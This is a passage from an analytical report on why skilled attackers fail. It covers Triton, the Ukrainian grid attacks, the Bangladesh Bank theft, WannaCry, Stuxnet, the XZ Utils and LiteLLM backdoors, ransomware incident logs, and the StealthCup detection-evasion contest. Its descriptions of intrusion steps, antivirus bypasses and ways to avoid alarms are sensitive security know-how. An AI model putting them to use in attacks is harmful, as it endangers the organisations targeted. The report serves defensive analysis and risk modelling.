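Even without its faults, Triton might not have caused an explosion. Dragos points out that an attacker can stop a plant fairly easily by upsetting its safety system, but damaging it takes detailed knowledge of the physical process, which is probably impossible to collect over a network alone. An analyst writing for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suspected that a second program was meant to accompany Triton and push the refinery into a dangerous state. He also thought the attackers might have been using the refinery as a test site. In that case, they lost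 a secret weapon and a place to practise, but were not about to sabotage the refinery.

The actual result was a stoppage of more than a week, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*. By the definitions used here, the June failure was a recoverable error, though only because nobody understood it. The August failure ended the campaign. Some weeks later, the attackers returned to the company's office network to search its records for how the staff had handled the shutdown. Prosecutors say the team tried and failed in 2018 to break into an American company that ran similar refineries. In April 2019, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) reported finding the same attacker inside a second industrial site, in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*.

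### Ukraine's grid in December 2016

In December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies for up to six hours. They did it by operating the companies' own control systems, as Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes. A year later a group with close ties to the first one attacked a transmission substation in Kyiv, this time with software, known as Industroyer or Crashoverride, that did the switching automatically.

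*Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the second operation from the victim's logs. The attackers may have sent their first malicious emails in January 2016, and they were in the office network by October at the latest. On 1 December they reached a machine that gave them access to the control network, created two privileged accounts there and switched off the machine's log, all within about a minute. On 12 December they turned to a group of database servers connected to much of the equipment. From there they tried one administrator's password on more than 100 named machines, which means they already had a list. Over the next few days they checked their access, and on 17 December they distributed the malware, which they had set to go off that night.

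Little of this took unusual skill. Slowik writes that even a junior security tester would recognise the methods. The attackers used a common administration tool that was two years out of date and a barely disguised version of a well-known password stealer. An alert defender could have stopped them at several points, but nobody did.

The software opened the circuit breakers, and part of Kyiv lost power. Two hours later, a second component was due to make the control computers unusable and delete the files needed to restore them. The third part of the plan was an attack on the protective relays, devices that disconnect a power line when too much current flows through it. The attackers' program could freeze one model of Siemens relay through a flaw that Siemens had fixed the year before. But it reversed the order of the numbers in each network address, so its messages never reached the relays,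 and Slowik calls this component "effectively useless". The attackers had written the list of targets into the program itself, so even if they had noticed the fault in time, they couldn't have fixed it just by supplying a corrected list.

SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that power in Ukraine came back after just over an hour. That made the attack much milder than the one in 2015. The hackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of machines but reached fewer than they wanted.

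In a later paper for Dragos, where he was then a researcher, Slowik argued that the blackout was only preparation. With the control computers out of action, engineers would have gone to the substation to restore power by hand. If the relays had been disabled by then, nothing would have protected the equipment from a surge, and repairs might have taken months. His argument rests mainly on the order of the steps, because disabling relays after the lights are out makes sense only if the attacker is waiting for the power to return. Dragos calls this the "most-likely intention" in the paper's abstract.

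He is less sure that it would have worked. Transmission networks have other safeguards, and he writes that the attack's effect remains unclear even if every component had functioned. Dragos had read the operation differently in 2017, when it thought that much of the attack looked like a proof of concept and that even an attack on several sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days. There is good evidence that the relay attack failed because of a programming error, and it is plausible but unproven that the error prevented serious damage.

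### The Bangladesh Bank transfers

In February 2016 hackers sent orders from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from the Bangladeshi account. They stole $81 million. The FBI attributes the theft to Park Jin Hyok's North Korean group. A spelling mistake by the hackers saved only a small part of the remaining money, though many retellings credit it with saving all of it.

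The preparation took about a year. The group entered the bank's network in early 2015, and that May somebody opened accounts under false names at a branch of a Philippine bank in Manila. The hackers studied how the staff in Dhaka used SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment orders. They wrote malware to hide their orders and stop the office printer from printing the confirmations. They timed the orders for a Thursday night, before the Bangladeshi weekend. By the time the staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, New York was closed for its own weekend, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines.

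Most of the money stayed where it was because the New York Fed did not carry out 30 of the 35 orders, worth about $850 million. Reuters reported in July 2016 that the Fed had at first rejected all 35 because the hackers had left out the names of the intermediary banks. The hackers recovered from this error by correcting the orders and sending them again, and the Fed then paid five. According to Reuters, the others were stopped largely by luck. The Philippine branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company and a tanker under American sanctions against Iran. The match led staff to look more closely, and they found the payments suspicious.

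One of the five orders that the Fed had paid sent $20 million to a Sri Lankan charity, but the hackers had misspelled "Foundation" in its name as "Fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, asked about the name, and the payment was reversed before anyone could collect it. A bank in Sri Lanka had also thought the sum too large for such a customer, so the transfer might have failed even if the name had been spelled correctly.

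| Part of the $951 million | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held back by the New York Fed | about $850 million | 89% |
| Reversed after the misspelling | $20 million | 2% |
| Paid to the accounts in Manila | $81 million | 9% |

Casinos in Manila then helped to hide most of the $81 million, of which investigators recovered about $15 million in the first year.

The hackers failed to get about nine tenths of the money they tried to take, yet few bank robberies have ever brought in more. The campaign could be counted as either reaching its objective or failing to. The street name is also hard to call an error. The hackers might have checked the sanctions lists before choosing a branch, but nobody plans for that sort of coincidence.

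### WannaCry's payment system and off switch

WannaCry, which the FBI attributes to the same group, started spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread without any help from users by exploiting a Windows flaw with an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had leaked a month earlier. Within a few days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

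WannaCry's first fault was a check it ran before encrypting anything. It tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher (not the Hutchins of the Lockheed Martin paper), found the address on the first afternoon and saw that nobody owned it. He registered it for about $11 to count infected machines, and only afterwards learned that he had stopped the attack.

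Nobody outside the group knows what the check was for. Hutchins guessed that it was a clumsy way of detecting a researcher's test machine, since such machines often simulate an answer from any address. In that case the attackers could have avoided the mistake by varying the address, and they would have lost nothing by leaving the check out. The check could also have been a deliberate off switch, but then leaving the address for anyone to buy was careless.

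The second fault was in the payment system. WannaCry was supposed to give each victim a different bitcoin address so that the attackers could tell who had paid. The security company Symantec found that a programming error made it fall back on the same three addresses for everyone. The attackers could not match payments to victims, and word soon spread that paying was pointless. The attackers released a corrected version, but most infected machines had the faulty one.

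WannaCry's three bitcoin accounts contained about $140,000 from a few hundred payments when somebody emptied them in August 2017. If one in ten of the 200,000 victims had paid $300, the group would have collected $6 million. According to the security company Kryptos Logic, WannaCry also crashed many Windows XP computers before it could encrypt anything, and a crashed computer could not pass it on.

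Some analysts doubt that the group wanted money. They think it aimed to cause disruption, or that an unfinished version of the malware got out early. The payment error would ruin an extortion scheme but hardly matter to a saboteur, whereas the web address stopped the attack whatever its purpose.

### Crashes and delays that led to discovery

WannaCry was impossible to overlook, but a minor side effect on one person's computer can expose other malware meant to stay hidden for months or years.

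Stuxnet, a sabotage program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was built to destroy centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. According to Dragos, its developers knew which speeds would make a centrifuge burst and had the plant's own Siemens equipment run the centrifuges at those speeds. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, investigated a complaint from a customer in Iran whose computers kept crashing and restarting, and its researcher Sergey Ulasen found Stuxnet on them.

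By that time Stuxnet had probably done much of its damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded from inspectors' records that Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Stuxnet had also spread far beyond Natanz, reaching about 100,000 computers by September 2010, according to Symantec. The New York Times reported in 2012 that a programming error had let it escape from the plant. Symantec's researchers had found, however, that the developers deliberately made later versions spread more aggressively, so they may have knowingly accepted the risk of escape. The more widely it spread, the more likely it became that some computer would malfunction. The crashes exposed the operation and may have prevented further damage to the centrifuges, but they came too late to prevent the first wave.

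As far as anyone knows, the attackers who hid a backdoor in XZ Utils never got to use it. XZ Utils is a set of free data compression programs included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project, and over the next two years gained the trust of the volunteer who ran it. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, complained that the volunteer was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 published a release containing the backdoor, which on some Linux systems would have let anyone with a secret key take over the machine through its remote login service.

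Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logins to his test machine were using far too much processor time. A login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3 before a software update. He had also seen odd warnings from a program that checks for memory errors. He traced both problems to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had been in released versions for about five weeks and had reached mainly test versions of Linux. If he had not found it, it might have spread to a large share of the world's servers.

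Jia Tan had already dealt with one error, memory warnings that had attracted other developers' attention. A second release in March was partly meant to remove the warnings, but it left the delay in place. Some analysts suspect that the attackers were in a hurry, because the developers of another Linux component were about to remove the connection the backdoor depended on. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

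In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole the credential for publishing LiteLLM, a free software package that lets programs use AI models from many companies, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The group uploaded two malicious versions, and the attack was over within hours. Both versions collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency files and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch, the company that found the malware, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also tried to spread through its victims' cloud systems.

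The first version took effect only when a program loaded the package, while installing the second was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The second version ran each time Python started, but it also started Python itself, which launched the malware again and again until the computer ran out of memory. FutureSearch calls the crash "a bug in the malware". According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a tool that had installed LiteLLM in the background when his machine froze, and he traced the problem to the new file. He confirmed it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also suggested whom to tell at PyPI (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

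Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that the attackers published the first version at 10.39 and the second at 10.52, that McMahon discovered the malware at 11.48, and that PyPI had deleted both versions by 15.27. In the meantime, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public warning with comments, and somebody closed it from the project owner's account, which FutureSearch took as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too. FutureSearch lost no user data. Anyone else who installed either version in those hours may have had every password on the machine stolen, so the error shortened the theft without preventing it. The first version did not have this error and could have gone unnoticed for longer.

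### Did they fail at the untested step?

These cases suggest that skilled teams get through dozens of ordinary steps and then fail at a rare one they had not practised. In both Triton and the attack on Ukraine's relays, the attackers moved through office and control-room networks with methods they had used many times, then failed when they used newly written software on specialised equipment. The fault in the Ukrainian relay program was elementary, and one trial against a real relay should have revealed it. Triton was harder to test, because its developers could have bought a controller but could hardly have rehearsed on a copy of the refinery. Their first attempt was in effect the test, and they improved the software afterwards.

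LiteLLM and XZ Utils fit this pattern less well. The faults were in new code, but neither attack depended on rare equipment, so the attackers could have tested their software on an ordinary computer. TeamPCP published its second version 13 minutes after the first, which left little time for testing unless it had prepared both in advance. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer attributes many failed operations to a trade-off between speed, the strength of the effect and control over it. Haste may have contributed to the errors in both attacks.

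The other three cases count against the pattern. At Bangladesh Bank the hardest technical part, the malware in the payment system, worked well enough, and the trouble came from a missing bank name, a misspelt word and a street address. Researchers also link the group to an attempt on a Vietnamese bank a few months earlier, so it was not new to this kind of fraud. In WannaCry the hardest component worked because the NSA had built it, but the ransom collection failed. Stuxnet's builders had reportedly tested its attack on real centrifuges, and that attack succeeded at Natanz. The crashes that exposed Stuxnet happened on ordinary office computers.

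So the cases better support the narrower claim that attackers fail at steps they haven't tested under real conditions, whether those steps are rare or routine. Stuxnet shows that a team with the money to build a copy of its target can make even a very unusual step work. WannaCry's payment system had probably never handled so many victims at once.

"Dozens of steps" is also hard to check. The attack in Slowik's logs has perhaps ten distinct stages, but more than 100 if each machine on which the attackers tried the password counts separately. The cases also cannot show that most ambitious operations fail at the end, because the selection favours late failures. A team that can't get past the first login causes no shutdown, so it doesn't make the news and nobody writes a post-mortem. Some of the teams here may have abandoned several other targets at an early stage.

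These cases show that the chance of failure varies widely between steps. Attackers usually have time to retry an ordinary step that fails, as they did with the rejected payment orders. The final step of a sabotage operation tends to be the least tested and the most visible, and the Triton attackers got a second chance at it only because their victim misread the first failure. An estimate that gives every step the same chance of success would be too pessimistic about the early steps and too optimistic about the last one.

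## Failed commands in everyday intrusions, from incident-response logs

Attacks on refineries and central banks are rare. Criminals carry out most intrusions, and their mistakes are smaller. Many of them want to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. Windows logs events such as the start of a service or the creation of an account, and security software records what it blocks. An investigator can put these entries in order to get a rough list of what the operator did, including what failed. Huntress' *Trial, Error, and Typos* criticizes published reports for showing intruders following a playbook without obstacles, when the logs often show people experimenting and reacting to failure.

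### One attacker at three companies

In November 2025 Huntress handled break-ins at three of its customers: a housing developer, a manufacturer and a company that provides shared business services. The attacker used similar servers and programs in all three, so Huntress concluded that one person or group was responsible. The attacker apparently got in each time through a flaw in a page on the customer's website that allowed them to run commands on the web server.

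At the housing developer, on 6 November, the attacker queried the server for basic information, such as who its administrators were, and then tried to download a malicious program onto it. Windows Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, blocked the download. Without disabling Defender, the attacker switched to a different program, which Defender did not recognise. Huntress could not establish how this second program reached the server. The attacker made three attempts to start it before it ran, and the logs contain no crash that would explain the failures.

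None of these failures stopped the intrusion. The defenders detected the attacker when a successful request for the name of the account in use set off an alert. They cut the server off from the network soon after the new program started.

At the manufacturer, on 17 November, the attacker set Defender to ignore certain folders and file types, and checked that the change had taken effect. They then installed a remote-control program under a name that suggested Windows' own updates. They installed it as a service, which Windows is supposed to start automatically after every restart. The service failed to start, and failed again 19 seconds later. On 25 November the attacker repeated almost the same steps with the same files at the services company, and the service failed to start there too.

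Huntress thinks the attacker changed how they dealt with Defender because of what happened on 6 November. The attacker did not learn from the failed service in the same way, although they had eight days to find out what was wrong with it. Perhaps they never knew it had failed, since Windows records a failed start in the victim's log and someone sending commands through a web page may see little of the result.

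The attacker also didn't keep applying what they had learned about Defender. The housing developer needed time to review the code of its faulty page, and on 1 December the attacker came back through it. This time they ran a malicious program without first setting Defender to ignore it. Defender marked the program as possibly unwanted but took no action until it received an update almost 48 hours later and removed it. On 8 December the attacker returned through the same page and installed a commercial remote-access program. The defenders then disconnected the server again. If the attacker was a group, different members may have worked on different victims, which would explain why one of them didn't use what another had learned.

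Huntress reports no theft or encryption at any of the three companies, so the attacker probably failed overall at each one. But the failed commands were only a small part of the reason. The attacker recovered from most of them, and got two more chances at the housing developer because the page had not been repaired.

### Failures on the way to a successful attack

An organisation installed Huntress' software in early November 2025, after Warlock ransomware had already struck it. The intruders had installed Velociraptor, a tool for investigating break-ins, and misused it for remote control. They also opened further connections, spread through the network and left a ransom note. Huntress' *Velociraptor Misuse, Pt. II* shows from the Windows logs that much of this went wrong at first.

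The operator tried to install a tunnel, a connection that carries their traffic out of the network through a well-known company's servers, but Defender removed it three times. The operator then logged in to the machine, switched Defender off and installed the tunnel. They also tried to start a remote-login program that apparently was not installed on that machine, and about a dozen seconds later they checked whether it was running. On another machine, they failed twice to create a user account because the command lacked one necessary word. They included the word on the third attempt, which created the account.

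These errors were all recoverable, and the intruders got as far as the ransom note. On 12 November the victim ran a decryption program, which suggests that the company had obtained it from the attackers, and Defender removed that too. The note that came with the program said the weakness was in the company's Windows update server, but the evidence pointed to SharePoint, a document-sharing program. Huntress suspects that the sentence was left over from another case.

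Warlock's operators also prepare for failures. Trend Micro's *Dissecting a Warlock Attack* describes a January 2026 intrusion in which they spent 15 days in the network before launching the ransomware. They had several separate ways of staying in contact with the machines, so losing one would not have cut them off.

An attack with Qilin, another ransomware program, succeeded although all three files the operator was seen trying to run on one machine failed. According to Huntress' *Looking Through a Pinhole at a Qilin Ransomware Attack*, the operator copied the files to the machine on 11 October 2025. The first was a script for listing who had logged in remotely, and Windows refused to run it because the machine did not allow scripts. The operator then switched off Defender and tried the second, which appears to have been a program for stealing passwords, but its installer failed. The third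 crashed on launch seven seconds later. About two hours after the operator switched off Defender, somebody logged in again, and ransom notes began to appear within 20 seconds. Huntress thinks the operator had launched the ransomware from another machine against the network's shared folders.

### Data stolen, nothing encrypted

Ransomware groups usually steal a company's files before locking them, and then threaten to publish the stolen copies. If an error late in the attack prevents the locking, they can still make that threat.

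Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) describes how one operator of the ransomware group Devman broke into a company's network in July 2025. The operator logged in on 12 July with a valid administrator account, probably stolen through an unpatched flaw in the company's VPN device. Within an hour they had collected more administrators' passwords, and within a little over ten hours of the first login they had copied gigabytes of data to a cloud storage service.

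Much of the rest didn't work. The operator disguised one remote-control program as part of Windows but never started it. An attack on the company's backup software only crashed a program, because the company had already patched the flaw. On the fourth day the operator installed a second remote-control program but had set it up so badly that it failed at every attempt.

The operator also left evidence behind. Investigators found the username and password of the storage account that held the stolen data, a list of the passwords the operator had collected, and tools in the Recycle Bin. Huntress' *The Gentlemen (Ransomware) in Disguise* describes another criminal who cleared three of the machine's logs but left the others.

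Airbus Protect blames the failure to encrypt on greed, because the operator stayed three more days after stealing the data. On the fourth day they tried to copy files from the first machine they had entered, and security software, which the victim had installed on only part of its network, raised the alarm. Elsewhere in its account, Airbus Protect says the attempts to set up remote control led to the detection. The defenders installed the software on the remaining machines, isolated the suspicious ones and removed the operator by the end of the fifth day.

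"Greed" may be unfair. Companies with working backups have less reason to pay, so an operator who plans to encrypt has to deal with the backups first, and this one had just tried and failed. The operator may have spent some of the extra time preparing the encryption. Either way, the intrusion was detected too late to prevent the theft. Airbus Protect rates the operator's skill as low to medium, yet Devman's website listed 129 victims between July 2025 and February 2026. The group made that list itself, and other members may have been more careful than this operator.

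In another attack, the operators of Akira caused their own failure by restarting a machine in Safe Mode to avoid security software, most of which does not run in that reduced form of Windows. TechRadar's *Ransomware gang crashes own attack* reports Huntress' finding that the encryption program then ran out of memory. When the operators restarted the machine normally, a scheduled Defender scan found the program and removed it. They kept the data they had stolen. Huntress warns that the same method might have worked on a machine with more memory, so this was another failure at a step the attackers had probably not tested under the conditions they met.

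### Mishaps with the loot and the ransom

Intruders can still make mistakes in the extortion after they have left the network. In *Ransomware mishaps*, Travers collected five errors that investigators at the security company Sophos had come across around 2021, four of which concern the stolen data.

- Operators of the ransomware Avaddon threatened to publish a victim's files. The victim was having trouble restoring some of them and asked the attackers to go ahead. They did, and the victim got the files back.
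- Operators of Maze stole a large number of files and then found them unreadable, because another gang had encrypted them a week earlier.
- Operators of Mount Locker published a sample of stolen data and could not understand why the victim still refused to pay. The data belonged to a different company.
- One group left the login details of its storage server on the victim's machine. The victim logged in and deleted all the stolen data.

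In the fifth case the operators of Conti encrypted everything on a machine, including the remote-access program they had installed to control it.

The group with the storage server and the Devman operator made the same mistake, but only the first is known to have lost its stolen data because of it. Peter Mackenzie, who led the Sophos investigators, said such mistakes happen partly because several gangs may buy access to the same victim and defenders pressure them to hurry. That explanation fits the Maze case well, but the Mount Locker case looks more like poor record-keeping.

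### When the encryption itself is faulty

A fault in the program that encrypts the files can hand the victim the key or leave nobody with one.

VolkLocker, the ransomware of a pro-Russian group of politically motivated hackers called CyberVolk, is a recent example of the first kind. The security company SentinelOne reported in December 2025 that the program locks all of a victim's files with a single master key, saves a copy of that key in a readable file on the same computer and never deletes it. A victim who finds the key can unlock everything without paying. SentinelOne thought the developers had probably left in a function meant for testing. The fault is confirmed, but nobody has published a count of victims who used it to recover their files.

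A victim's belief that someone cracked the encryption is weak evidence that the attackers made a mistake. Krebs on Security's *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud* (2026) covers the indictment of a co-founder of a Florida company that claimed to restore locked data without paying the attackers. FBI agents posed as both a victim and the gang. Prosecutors allege that he secretly agreed to buy the key from the fake gang for about $6,000 and charged the fake victim $16,010 for the supposed recovery. Some real victims may think they recovered their data through an attacker's mistake when they actually paid a ransom through a middleman.

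VECT is a ransomware service whose operators announced in March 2026 a partnership with TeamPCP, the group behind the malicious LiteLLM versions. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) reports that the program permanently damages every file larger than 128 kilobytes, a size many ordinary documents exceed.

VECT divides a file larger than 128 kilobytes into four equal parts and encrypts up to 32 kilobytes at the start of each. Decrypting these four pieces takes the attackers' secret key and a different random number for each piece. The program overwrites each random number in memory with the next and saves only the last one to disk, so even the attackers cannot restore the first three pieces. Files of up to 128 kilobytes need only one random number and remain recoverable. The versions for Windows, Linux and a widely used system for running virtual machines all have this fault, as did an earlier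 version.

Check Point calls VECT in practice a wiper, a program that destroys data. This is fair for a file just above the limit, which loses about three quarters of its content. But Check Point's description implies that no file loses more than about 96 kilobytes, because everything outside the four pieces is unchanged. A large database would probably not open, since its beginning is missing, but specialists might salvage much of it. Hackread's *Paying Ransom Won’t Help as VECT 2.0 Ransomware Destroys Data Irreversibly* quotes researchers at Halcyon, another company, who also found the fault and wrote more cautiously that it "may render decryption and ransom payment ineffective".

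The fault harms the victims first, and a company that doesn't know about it may still pay. According to Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, the group claimed to have attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" within two months, though Check Point found only two victims on the group's website. The fault harms the attackers once it is public, because victims then have much less reason to pay, as happened when word spread about WannaCry's payment system.

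Less spectacular faults are common. In IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?*, Joe Hoosech, who heads investigations at the insurer Cowbell, estimates that decryption programs recover only some of the data in roughly a quarter of the cases in which victims pay. His figure comes from experience rather than a published count. These faults have evidently not stopped victims from paying.

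### The count that nobody has published

To compare AI agents with people at the level of commands, one would need to know how many of a human operator's commands fail in a real intrusion and how many work. It is the figure the reliability baseline most needs, and nobody appears to have published it. The vendors' reports contain failures without a total to divide them by:

| What the operator tried | Failures | What happened next |
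|---|---|---|
| Start a program on the housing developer's server | Two or three | It ran, for unknown reasons |
| Install a tunnel (Warlock) | Three | Worked after the operator switched off Defender |
| Create an account (Warlock) | Two | Worked after the operator corrected the command |
| Start the service at the manufacturer | Two | Never started |
| Start the same service at the services company | At least one | Never started |
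| Run three files (Qilin) | One each | Somebody launched the ransomware, probably from another machine |
| Run the second remote-control program (Devman) | Every attempt | Never ran |

In both Warlock cases, the operator changed something before the attempt that worked. This is consistent with what the honeypot studies found about operators who look for the cause of a failure. But these seven episodes can't be used to estimate a rate, because vendors picked them for being instructive.

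Honeypots record every command, but these two honeypot studies don't report what share of intruders' commands fail either. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) covers 49,495 sessions in which a visitor entered commands. The researchers judged from keystroke timing that only 46 of them involved a person. Those people entered 6.39 commands each on average, or fewer than 300 in all, and the study does not count how many failed. *A First Step Towards Understanding Real-world Attacks on IoT Devices* (2020) reports only that 13% of sessions contained at least one successful command. It also classifies 39% of attacks as probably human, a far higher share than in the 2022 study, based on the name that the visitor's software gives when connecting. This is weaker evidence than keystroke timing because a program can give any name.

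A honeypot's designers can also control how many commands fail. One of the three machines in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* was set to accept a command one time in three and otherwise return an error or an insult at random. A failure rate measured on that machine would mainly reflect its settings rather than the intruders' mistakes.

Even a correct failure rate could mislead if it mixed different kinds of attempts. Alata and colleagues recorded 248,717 login attempts on their honeypot, of which 344 succeeded. More than 99.8% failed, but the intruders still got in because a program was guessing passwords and each wrong guess took them almost no effort.

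The nearest thing to a count of failures by cause comes from a laboratory. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) reports on small scripted attacks from a public collection that defenders use to test their alarms. All 13 scripts for one technique failed, 11 of them because security software recognised them. All 11 scripts for another failed, mostly because they lacked the necessary privileges or files. Of 12 scripts for a third technique, two worked without trouble. The causes resemble those in the Huntress cases, but a script doesn't look for another way in when it fails, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a human intruder would fail.

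Security companies could produce the missing figure from logs they already have. They would have to judge every command in every intrusion from a given period, including the routine intrusions. This is difficult because a log often contains the command without its result. In the Warlock intrusion, Huntress thought that the operator's attempt to read a file had probably failed because they had typed a Linux command on a Windows machine. But the operator had sent it through PowerShell, a Windows command program that accepts the Linux command's name as a synonym for one of its own. The command may well have been valid, and the operator may have found no useful file to read.

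Logs can also be wrong about which actions succeeded. In its report on another intrusion, Huntress notes that Windows records some anonymous logins as successful when they may not have been. In that case, the victim's VPN device had recorded the intruder logging out but not logging in. The analysts call such data "incomplete, fragmented, or often simply missing". They had a much fuller view of only one person, the criminal who installed Huntress' program on their own computer and whose daily activities they could follow for weeks.

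The selection of cases matters as much as the quality of the logs. Nearly all of these reports come from companies that sell protection, and like court records they leave out the operators whom nobody caught. Where the vendor stepped in early, as at the housing developer, the record also ends before it is clear whether the operator would have recovered. Huntress complains that the usual report leaves out failed commands, which would bias the record in the other direction, toward too few failures. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the cases can't show whether a typical operator fails more or less often than these did.

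Without such figures, people who model ransomware have to ask experts to guess. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert who estimated how many attacks a group can carry out cites "the lack of useful historical info" and thinks the number could easily be wrong by a factor of about three. New logs may also be harder to use as a record of human work. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack, reported in November 2026, in which a person at the keyboard and an AI agent each did part of the work. It was the first of its kind that his team at the security company Bitdefender had investigated.

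## Human operators under observation, from experiments and surveys

Nobody can tell from a real intrusion how many other teams attacked similar networks and gave up. To find out how often attackers give up, researchers build a network themselves, invite skilled people to attack it, count everyone who starts and record the alarms. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, because the participants don't risk arrest and the researchers decide how hard the network is to break into.

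### StealthCup

An intrusion detection system monitors computers or network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) tested how much these systems miss when attackers try to stay quiet, by holding a contest in which teams lost points for every alarm. The 52 participants formed 12 teams from five countries. Nine teams came from security companies and three from universities and research groups, so many of the players were penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The overall winners received four iPhones.

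Each team attacked its own copy of the same network, which had an office part and an industrial part with a simulated controller for a water pump. The teams started from a computer inside the office network, so they did not have to break in first. They had to create an administrator account with control of the whole office domain, and tamper with the pump controller until a safety valve opened, which represented a chemical spill.

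The organisers weighted each alarm by severity and added up the results, and the lowest total won. A critical alarm from one system added 500 points and a low-level alarm from another added 0.05, so one of the first counted as much as 10,000 of the second.

Eight of the 12 teams reached the office objective, and one of them, Team 2, also reached the industrial one. Two other teams got into the industrial network without reaching the objective. Late in the event the organisers gave two further teams logins for it, and one of those then opened the valve. (The count of eight may be slightly low. Teams had to submit a written account when they claimed an objective, and two teams submitted accounts although the organisers' list of events shows no office success for them.)

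Team 2's route had about eight steps. It captured a login that an office computer sent out automatically, used it to list the network's accounts and cracked the password of a poorly protected one. In the shared files it found archived emails with a photograph of the controller that showed its default password. A badly configured certificate service then gave it administrator rights, which completed the first objective. It then moved to a machine that linked the two networks, recovered the master password of a user's password manager and logged in to an engineer's workstation. It used the password from the photograph to load an altered program onto the controller.

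This was also the least stealthy of the successful campaigns. Team 2 came last for stealth in the office contest, which Kern and colleagues attribute to its focus on completing the whole route. The team wrote its only account after completing both objectives. If it claimed them together, its office score may also include alarms from the industrial network.

The organisers compared the teams' accounts with the alarms from seven set-ups of four detection products. Of 32 attack techniques, 11 raised no alarm in any set-up. In tests beforehand, the organisers' specially written rules had caught every planned attack route, so some teams must have found variations that the rules didn't cover. A team that picked four of the 32 techniques at random would avoid every alarm about once in a hundred tries, so avoiding alarms depended on choosing techniques well. It also depended on how a player ran them,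 since the same command set off an alarm through one kind of remote-control tool but not through another.

### What the rules gave the attackers

The contest had three rules that no real intruder enjoys.

Any team could reset to a fresh copy of the network and a score of zero. The first reset required only a 15-minute wait, and later ones multiplied the team's penalty. Each copy had new usernames and passwords but the same weaknesses in the same places. Seven of the eight successful teams used at least one reset.

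| Team | First reached the office objective (UTC) | Resets | Minutes from a reset to the next success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.51 | 1 | None listed |
| 2 | 10.16 | 1 | 69 |
| 3 | 11.42 | 2 | 81, then 44 |
| 4 | 11.27 | 1 | 71 |
| 6 | 15.15 | 0 | |
| 7 | 13.40 | 2 | 63, then 48 |
| 8 | 16.15 | 2 | 77 |
| 9 | 10.49 | At least 1 | 50 |

Six teams had already succeeded before their first listed reset, so they mostly used resets to repeat the same route with fewer alarms. This took them between 44 and 81 minutes, including the wait. Only Team 8 clearly reset before succeeding, and it did so twice. In a real network, traces of the first attempt stay in the logs, and defenders may have read them before the second.

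Team 6 came closest to real conditions. It had no resets and won the office contest for stealth, but it reached the objective five hours after the fastest team.

Under the second rule, a scoreboard showed each alarm almost as soon as it happened, so players could see which action had given them away and try something else. Real intruders usually have to guess whether anyone has noticed them, and may find out only when they lose access. The organisers had planted decoy files that raised an alarm when copied. These caught teams in early runs, but in later runs the teams seem to have left them alone. Scores improved steeply over the day, which Kern and colleagues attributed to this kind of learning.

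Thirdly, the organisers switched off everything that would have blocked an attack, so security software reported a password-stealing program but let it run. Windows Defender removed the Warlock operator's tunnel three times, but in the contest the tunnel would have worked at the first attempt. Nobody acted on the alarms either, so teams only lost points for setting them off. A real defender can end a campaign at the first critical alarm by disconnecting a machine, as happened to the attacker at the housing developer.

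Some conditions also made the contest harder than a real campaign. The teams had hours instead of the months that state groups have, and they could not study the network in advance. The rules barred them from deleting logs or disabling the detection systems, both of which ransomware operators routinely do. Overall, the conditions probably still favoured the attackers, because the organisers had also planted the weaknesses and checked that each step was feasible.

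An alarm among thousands of harmless ones may not lead anyone to the intruder. For Teams 2 and 6, more than 90% of the alarms from Wazuh, a free detection system, concerned harmless events such as ordinary logins. One commercial product raised no false alarms with the three teams that the researchers examined closely, but the commercial products also missed more of the attacks.

Kern and colleagues argue that the players behaved much like state hackers. They compared the contest with an American government warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that has broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. The players used all 28 of the warning's techniques that were possible in the test network. This is good evidence that the contest covered the right kind of work, but weak evidence of how well the players did it, because a clumsy team and a careful one can use the same technique.

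### Baits for hurried people

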